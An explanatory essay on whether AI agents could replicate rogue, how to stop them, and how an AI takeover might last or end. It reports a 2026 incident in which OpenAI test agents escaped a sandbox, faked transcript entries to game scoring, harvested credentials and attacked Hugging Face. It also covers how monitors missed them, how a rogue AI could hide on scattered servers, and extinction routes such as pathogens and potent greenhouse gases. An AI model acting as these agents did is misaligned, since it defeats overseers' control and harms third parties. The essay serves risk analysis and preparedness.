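In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of whether AI agents could support themselves and multiply without human help. It found no decisive barrier to their doing so. Agents good enough at fraud could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the proceeds of one common kind of email scam. They could use the money to obtain hardware and spread it over many small hidden sites, which could make it hard for the authorities to shut down all the agents.

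Hintze puts the price of renting one H200 for two days at $100 to $200. At that rate, the eight chips for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $150,000 to $290,000 a year. An income of $200 million would pay for roughly 700 to 1,400 such sets, each of which could work on many tasks at once. A 27-billion-parameter model on one chip would cost about $18,000 to $37,000 a year.

Honest work might not bring in even that much. If anyone can legally rent the same chip and run the same open-weight model, competition should push the price of the model's work down towards the cost of running it. A rogue agent would also have to pay to stay hidden, so it would probably have to turn to fraud or stolen computing power, and both give people a reason to look for it. METR's analysis is more convincing for agents that are better at crime than existing criminals, or that have abilities nobody can rent.

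The agents METR described were well beyond the models available when it wrote. Since then, models have got much better at the separate steps, the weights of capable models have become free to download, and agents have copied a working model from machine to machine in tests. In 2026 some agents also acted without permission outside the systems their developers had set up for them. These developments remove much of the doubt about whether agents can copy themselves, but little of the doubt about whether they can last. Palisade's longest chain ran for less than three hours on computers with planted flaws, and its agents did not have to earn any money. An agent that depends on rented chips has to pay for them every month, whereas Conficker only needed people to keep neglecting their computers. An agent that made its own chips and electricity would not have to pay rent, but it would need an industrial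 economy of its own to make them.

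## Stopping AI agents that have acted without permission

If an AI agent runs on somebody else's hardware, the owner can easily stop it by switching the hardware off, but first has to find out that the agent is doing something wrong. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack ended.

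### The break-in at Hugging Face

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking flawed software. It ran the agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that no model has solved 198 of the tasks, and that some may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to get a passing score without doing the task. In the process, they found one another and got out of the sandbox.

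Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI didn't state in its own report how many agents took part, but it called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

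In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several server clusters. But they seem to have been trying only to get a better score. OpenAI thinks they were looking for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR also found that some agents crashed or ended their own runs in experiments meant to help the others. The incident is therefore a poor test of whether people can stop agents that are trying to survive, though it is a good test of whether people notice misbehaving agents.

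### How long it took to notice

Much of the early trouble involved an internal server that supplied the agents with software. The agents used it to leave one another messages and later to reach the internet.

| What the agents did | Began | Noticed | Stopped | What went on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared messages and got online | Messages on 12 May, internet by 26 May | Around 26 May, by an OpenAI team | 5 July, when OpenAI took the server offline | New message board on 8 July |
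| Took control of the server | 26 June | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | 5 July | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again on 8 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | 13 July, when Hugging Face cut their access | Agents kept running at OpenAI |
| Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July | 19–20 July | Related models ran until 23 July, and one version until 29 July |

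According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face dates the first hostile action slightly earlier, to 9 July, and counts roughly 17,600 actions in total.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym tests, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. Engineers rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

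Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner than OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a separate alarm. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

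The separate alarm had gone off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI then took until 23 July to shut down everything it knew to be running on the family of models behind most of the attack. It evidently had trouble listing what was running on its own machines, because on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since found. That version wasn't hiding, but hardly anyone was using it.

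Delay would matter much more if the agents had been copying themselves. If their number doubled every *d* days, then after *t* days there would be:

copies = starting number × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 128 in the week between the end of the attack and its discovery. Counting from the start of the attack, nine days before the discovery, it would become 512.

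Detection could probably be faster. For these tests, OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products, including a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later ran that reviewer on records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the test was preliminary, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and an attack is easier to catch when people already know what it looks like.

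Monitoring also requires reliable records. METR found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had faked some entries, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. All the fakes it noticed were small trials, aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people, but better fakes would be harder to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organizations mean different records.

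### What outlasted the agents

Switching off an agent doesn't take back what it stole or learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the server. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disable 311 file stores they had used for messages, and rebuild the whole cluster.

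The attack also continued after its main coordinators stopped. Early on 12 July many runs ended at the same moment, including those of every main coordinator METR identified. METR doesn't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scoring. But the remaining agents still copied private source code from Hugging Face on 13 July, before it cut them off. Losing the coordinators weakened the group but didn't stop it, although the group had to continue without them for little more than a day.

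The message board came back too, but this doesn't show that capable survivors rebuild, because no agent had to survive the shutdown for it to happen. OpenAI restarted the tests with a model whose training had included the period when agents were using the first board. OpenAI now believes the training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to share information. As with Emotet, people brought the problem back, though OpenAI did so by accident.

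The agents had also planted small programs on Hugging Face's servers and taken over a machine that somebody else was renting from Modal, a cloud company. This extended their reach well beyond OpenAI, but the models controlling the programs ran on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could switch them off once it knew which ones were responsible.

METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Containment would be much harder if an agent had copies on hardware its developer didn't control.

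### A rogue AI spread around the world

Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers the extreme version of this problem in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He imagines a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, can keep running without human maintainers, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three responses that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

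#### A nuclear pulse

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a piece of metal 1 cm long picks up:

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

This can permanently damage small components, and longer wires pick up more voltage. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, reducing the 500 volts to 50. Concrete and brick protect less. Modern electronics also usually have some protection against static shocks. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

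One explosion produces a field above 75% of full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. At the same rate, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500. The atmosphere would also need an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions, so a rogue AI that survived the first few would have a warning before the rest.

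The pulse would probably do more damage to power grids than to computers inside buildings. That could cut off a rogue AI's electricity, but people need the same grids for water, hospitals and food. Vermeer warns that the attack makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to threaten people more than it harms people's ability to respond. An AI with shielded machines or stored backups could lose less than people would. The attack therefore works best against an AI that depends on ordinary infrastructure, and people have other ways to stop that kind of AI.

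Other countries could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If people know where the AI is running, he thinks cutting the power there would be better.

#### Shutting down the internet

The goal of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating its copies. One method is to disrupt routing, the system networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might detect the change and undo it.

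A second method is to shut down the root of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be the easiest method. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A rogue AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names. People would find it much harder to do without names, so the shutdown might hurt them more than the AI.

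The third method is to disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer says that disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible, because private links and satellites would keep working. But disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables could disrupt most traffic.

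A partial shutdown would do more to stop copying than coordination. If it slowed a connection from 100 megabits per second to 1, sending a trillion-parameter model would take about 97 days instead of 23 hours, but a short text message would still arrive in a fraction of a second. Existing copies could keep working together, and they could keep multiplying inside any data centre whose internal network still worked.

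The harm to people would depend on how long the internet was shut down. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants all use it. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown might contain a rogue AI but couldn't eradicate it. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

#### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

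Digital vermin would have to change themselves quickly enough to survive a clever rogue AI's attempts to remove them. They would also slow down computers that people need. Vermeer suggests building a kill switch into them so that people can remove them afterwards, but he notes that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

Evolution could make an off switch fail even if the AI never found it. If random changes had broken the switch in a few copies, pressing it would stop all the others, and the survivors could repopulate the network, much as resistant bacteria do after treatment with a single drug.

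To beat a capable rogue AI, a hunter/killer AI may need almost as much freedom to act as its opponent has, and people might then lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks effectiveness and human control could be incompatible. But the hunters would have more hardware, because governments could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal or rent its computing power.

He considers AI tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown. They would also cause less direct damage. He suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to stop further spread, and the pulse as a last resort. The AI tools have to come before the shutdown because they need the network too.

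### Knowing whom to stop

All three options look poor partly because Vermeer assumed that one country would have to act alone and in a hurry. He concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, so that many of them could take smaller local steps quickly, and that preventing one is much better than relying on any of these responses.

To act together, governments would need to agree on who or what was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND explored this problem. In four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, participants played the US president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was key to shaping the international response.

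If a foreign government sent the agents, the United States might threaten it or retaliate. If nobody controls them, that government is another victim, and its help may be essential for shutting down copies on its territory. Mistaking one case for the other could start a war between the countries that most need to cooperate. In the Hugging Face attack, even the agents' developer didn't know they were responsible, so it couldn't have told anyone. A role-playing exercise can show what information officials would want first, but not which response would work.

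RAND has also published a report on emergency planning, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Some of the necessary planning is ordinary. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would define which warning signs require escalation and who has the authority to stop a run. Such rules, if clear, might have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff saw what the agents were doing but let them continue.

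### Whether data centres are too large to hide

Advanced AI may be easier to stop than Vermeer's scenario suggests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, because such a project needs large data centres that are hard to hide. If a rogue AI needs the same facilities, people should be able to find it and cut its power.

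This argument is strong for training new models, because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, and a site that holds them needs an unusually large power supply. The argument also applies when the only copy of a dangerous model is in one company's data centre, provided the company or its government is willing to turn that data centre off.

AI agents are much harder to find by their power use once a finished model has spread. A server with eight data-centre chips, enough for a trillion-parameter model, draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few household ovens. A thousand of these servers in one building would need at least 10 megawatts and would be hard to miss, but none would stand out from outside if each were in a separate building. Each server can also run many agents at once, so an attack by 700 agents wouldn't necessarily need a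 large data centre.

A rogue AI hiding on small, scattered servers might keep running and commit fraud or break into computers. But it would struggle to train a much more capable successor there, because training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data quickly. This limit would weaken if developers found ways to train leading models with far less hardware or over slow connections.

People can also know where a data centre is without knowing what its computers are doing. OpenAI knew where its own hardware was, yet its staff took days to connect the agents on it to the attack. A rogue AI could rent space alongside ordinary customers. If it used 1% of the capacity of each of 200 data centres, closing all 200 would stop it but also cut off everyone using the other 99%. Governments might accept that for a few days to prevent a catastrophe. But the model's weights would survive on disks,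 so somebody would have to find and erase them before turning the machines back on.

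## An AI that has already taken control

People can switch off a data centre only while they control it. Suppose an advanced AI has taken over the governments, armies and power stations that people would use against it. Nothing like this has happened, so any account of what would follow has to draw on engineering, history and biology.

### Stopping the AI and undoing the damage

Being able to destroy such an AI is different from being able to undo what it did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future but may go on living in comfort. Disempowerment could begin without a disaster, with people handing one decision after another to AI until they had no way to take them back.

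| | People can undo the damage | Nobody can undo the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fails, or somebody stops it | It seizes banks and power grids for a month, then loses them, and people repair what it broke | It kills everyone, then breaks down because nobody maintains its power supply |
| The AI survives | People win back their governments, but copies remain on scattered computers, as Conficker did | It rules for as long as people exist |

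Human extinction is permanent even if the AI fails the next day. If people survive without power, reversal depends largely on how resilient the AI is. Suppose the AI has a constant yearly chance *f* of losing control, and people have a constant yearly chance *h* of dying out, independently of each other. The chance that the AI loses control while there are still people is:

P(people outlast the AI) = *f* / (*f* + *h*)

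If *h* is 1 in a million, roughly the risk for a typical mammal species, the results are:

| Yearly chance that the AI loses control | Average length of its rule | Chance that people outlast it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 9% |

People would be likely to die out before the AI failed only if it were extraordinarily durable by the standards of human governments. But *h* would partly depend on the AI, which might protect people from asteroids or take over their farmland. People who outlasted the AI might still not regain control. After relying on it for food and medicine for 1,000 years, they could starve when it failed, and any survivors would have to recover from the collapse. People could also regain control without the AI failing, if it returned power voluntarily.

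### How an AI could stay in control for millions of years

In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could make a regime last for at least millions of years. They did not claim that this was likely. Their paper is now online as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

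Foreign armies ended some past regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Others fell to coups or changed when their leaders died. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies, and one staffed only by loyal AI systems would have nobody to stage a coup. Its leaders would not age, but Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

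Exact copying would preserve the regime's goals. Computers store information as digits, so they can repair small errors by keeping several copies and using the value most of them share. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, at least two of three copies will be wrong only about once in 330,000 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each part on several machines and comparing the answers.

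Distant backups protect against larger accidents. Suppose an AI keeps ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and rebuilds any lost site from the others before the next year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. Natural disasters would rarely reach every site. Even a very large asteroid impact or eruption does most of its worldwide damage by blocking sunlight, and an AI could get through the dark years on nuclear power or stored energy. Diseases wouldn't affect it. In the very long run it would have to leave the Earth, but with plenty of time to prepare.

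It could also watch for rebels. The paper considers assigning a human-level AI to watch each person, and calls the cost manageable. It gives a 2022 price of $10 an hour for hardware that may match a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the size of the world economy. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so another decade of such progress would cut the cost to between 2% and 100% of today's world economy. But Forethought thinks much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

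#### What the argument leaves out

The argument is about an institution that people set up deliberately, with the support of most of the world's economic and military powers and AI systems that reliably share its goals. The paper explicitly leaves out the question of whether a regime would be stable after a hostile AI takeover. A rogue AI could use the same backups and error correction, but it would have to win control first. It would then face the same problem its developers failed to solve, which is how to make sure that new AI systems share their creator's goals.

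Even exact copies may not avoid this problem, because they may not cooperate. The paper notes that copies of a selfish human mind could come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. The same could happen with copies of an AI whose goal refers to itself, such as keeping its own program running.

Goals can also drift as an AI learns. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but not that the program will reach the same conclusions after centuries of new experience. The paper suggests resetting AI systems often and having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. A regime that was still worried could ban philosophy or halt all technological progress. But an AI that stops learning loses some of the foresight and invention that the adaptability argument depends on. If it stops too early, it may never leave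 the Earth.

A majority vote doesn't help if every copy has the same flaw, because they will all give the same wrong answer. If the ten-site example included a 1 in a million chance per year of such a common-cause failure, the AI would last about a million years on average, whether it had ten sites or 10,000. Testing would find some shared flaws, but it can't cover situations the testers can't create. For example, nobody can find the two prime factors of a sufficiently large number, but any computer can check the answer instantly. Testers therefore couldn't trigger a flaw that appeared only when the AI saw the right pair of primes.

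Rivals are the remaining danger. A ruling AI can't easily supervise one that is much more capable, so it might have to ban better AI systems, including improved versions of itself. On hostile opponents, Forethought is most uncertain about computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than with many. The paper makes a strong case that accidents and old age would not end an AI regime, but it is less convincing about mistakes that every copy makes at once.

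### An AI that needs people

An AI that killed everyone would still need someone to run the power stations. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes this point in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that an AI could kill everyone on Earth within the same second. With today's industry, such an AI would probably destroy itself too, because power stations need fuel and repairs, and chips wear out. Making new chips takes a supply chain in which only a few companies can do each step, and much of the know-how is held only by engineers who learned it on the job.

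#### How long the machines would last

AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip lasts five to seven years, and data from Meta are roughly consistent with this. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. About 59% of them involved the chips or their memory, which is equivalent to about one fault a year for every ten chips. A restart fixes some faults, so the rate of permanent failure should be lower.

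Even if an AI with a million chips lost a tenth of its working chips for good every year, about 350,000 would still work after 10 years, 5,000 after 50 years and 27 after a century. Eight are enough to run a model with a trillion parameters. Old chips would probably fail faster, while spares that the AI kept switched off would last longer.

Electricity would run short much sooner, because coal and gas plants stop when nobody delivers fuel. But a server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which roughly 350 square metres of solar panels could supply on average, with batteries for the night. Solar panels usually last 25 to 30 years, though batteries wear out sooner. A few servers might therefore run for a decade or more if something could replace broken parts.

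An AI would need robots to rebuild an industry. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, compared with more than three billion human workers. Most of these robots stand in one place and repeat a task that people set up for them. To rebuild an industry, robots would have to make other robots faster than the old ones broke down. Robots made from scrap might be worse than the ones that built them, in which case the effort would gradually fail.

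An AI that killed everyone too early might doom itself, but probably not at once. It would have years, possibly decades, to get mines, power plants and chip factories working. It might not need to copy the existing supply chain, because people designed that to make billions of chips cheaply. An AI that needed only a few thousand could use slower methods that need simpler equipment, such as drawing the circuits with an electron beam.

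#### Waiting, keeping workers or building robots first

An AI that understood its dependence on people could wait. AI Impacts agrees that such an AI could practise every necessary skill before it acted, but argues that people would notice, because making chips and running a power grid are far harder to hide than dishonest intentions. This is true, but people might welcome the preparations. If robot-run factories made cheaper goods, companies would pay to build them. Once an AI controls the police and the army, it doesn't matter much whether people notice.

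The AI could also keep the workers it needs by paying them. Companies already get skilled people with different beliefs in many countries to work together this way, and an AI that controlled the companies could go on doing so. It would therefore not need to enslave or persuade such a varied group, which AI Impacts thinks would be difficult. The workers would have some power, since they could strike or sabotage the machines. This is probably people's best chance of reversing a takeover, but it would shrink as robots replaced the workers.

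A commenter on the post complains that it never tries to solve these problems as an AI would, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The criticism is fair, although most of the solutions take time. Depending on people gives an AI a reason to keep them alive until machines can replace them, but no reason to give people power.

The argument also depends on the AI caring about its future. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize control. But people sometimes kill others and then themselves, and an AI might similarly wipe out humanity and itself, either on purpose or because it misjudged how much it relied on people.

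### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Vermeer, who studied emergency measures against a rogue AI, also led a 2025 RAND study of whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for scenarios that would disprove this.

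The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would send up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

The team found disease more worrying. They thought a few thousand people could eventually restore the species, so a disease that killed 99.99% of people and left 800,000 would fall well short of extinction. To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. Still, the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them another way.

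Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. Global warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles.

These results support the hypothesis less than the team expected. Being numerous and widespread protects people against bombs, but a change in the atmosphere would reach every refuge. Isolation protects people from a disease only while nobody comes looking for them.

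Vermeer says an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep working without people. It would need the last because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would still have to kill the survivors. An AI that depended on human industry might stop working before it found them.

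#### Taking control first

The advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI wouldn't have to start by killing people. Conquerors usually frighten their opponents into giving up. In 1940 the Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or roughly 0.01% of the population. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

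The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy, because German troops had already overrun much of the country before the bombing. The occupation also ended five years later, when Allied armies drove the Germans out. After a worldwide takeover, there would be no outside army to do this unless it belonged to a rival AI.

The point about time is stronger. Suppose 1,000 communities are in hiding and the AI finds 5% of those remaining each year. If none of them founded new settlements, about 77 would be left after 50 years, six after a century, and on average fewer than one after about 135 years. Communities that split and spread faster than the AI found them could last indefinitely, much as polio does. But war, lack of money and politics have hindered human eradication campaigns, and an AI that controlled the world might face none of these obstacles.

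An AI that has taken control might not search for survivors. A few thousand people living by hunting would be no danger to an AI with an army, so only an AI that wanted everyone dead would have a reason to look for them. An indifferent AI could still kill them by changing the climate or covering their land with factories.

One reader of the reply rightly objects that it changes the question, because RAND deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. RAND asked how hard it would be to kill eight billion people who were still free to respond, while the Existential Risk Observatory considers people who have already lost control. The reply shows that being numerous and widespread protects people much less once they have lost control, but it doesn't show that an AI could take control from them.

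### If both people and AI are gone

If an AI killed everyone and then broke down, nothing could bring people back. But other life would probably survive, and intelligence might evolve again in the roughly one to two billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable for complex life.

The main reason to doubt this is an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Carter noticed people had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason for the speed of evolution to match the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than that, it should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it usually takes about as long as the Sun lasts, the match is a coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer,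 most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter thought this last explanation was the best, and concluded that human evolution had depended on one or two *hard steps*, each unlikely to happen in the time available.

Suppose evolution has to pass *n* equally hard steps before time *T* runs out. On the planets where it succeeds, the last step happens on average at:

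*T* × *n* / (*n* + 1)

With one hard step, people would be expected to appear halfway through Earth's habitable period, and with five, 83% of the way through. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. More recent estimates leave much less time, which puts people about 70–80% of the way through. That fits two to four steps best, although five would not be surprising. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) updated the count for this kind of reason.

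The most popular candidates for the hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues calculate that these were about 840 million years apart on average. If five hard steps had to fit into the Earth's habitable time, the average gap should be about a sixth of that time, or roughly 0.9 to 1.1 billion years, so the match is fairly good.

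After a catastrophe, evolution would have to repeat only the steps the survivors had not already passed. The table assumes that 1.5 billion years remain, that all the candidate steps are hard, and that each takes either 10 or 100 billion years on average.

| Most complex survivors | Hard steps to repeat | Chance if each takes 10 billion years | Chance if each takes 100 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
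| Animals | 1 | 14% | 1.5% |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Bacteria | 3 | 0.05% | Less than 1 in a million |

The chances depend heavily on which steps are hard. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) notes that Carter's original candidates for the hard steps were the genetic code and the final development of the brain. Every living thing already has the genetic code, so by his list even bacteria would have only one hard step left.

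Mills and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps. The early Earth could not have supported people, and perhaps not animals or complex cells either. On this view, each appeared fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and people came late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them. This would explain Carter's coincidence, because he had assumed that nothing external delayed evolution.

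If they are right, a second intelligent species would have much better prospects. The air already contains oxygen, and would continue to as long as plants and algae survived. The small mammals that survived the dinosaurs' extinction took 66 million years to evolve into people, and the Earth probably has at least 15 times that long left.

The evidence for hard steps is mostly that each candidate seems to have happened only once, but a step can look unique without being hard. Several lineages may have made the same step and all but one died out, or the first to make it may have left no room for others. Both could apply to people, who are the last of several toolmaking human species and now occupy most of the planet. If people were preventing other species from evolving intelligence, the extinction of people would remove that obstacle. But the other human species don't show that intelligence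 evolves easily, because they were close relatives and may have inherited the beginnings of it from one ancestor.

The changing environment also doesn't explain everything. Large animals lived on land for more than 200 million years before people did, with enough oxygen to breathe, and as far as anyone knows none of them built a technological society. This suggests that the last step is at least fairly hard, even if the earlier ones were not. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps argument, not to have disproved it.

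An AI could not easily wait for a new intelligent species to restart it. Ordinary disks and memory chips lose their data within decades, and intelligence would probably take millions of years to evolve again, even in the fastest plausible case.
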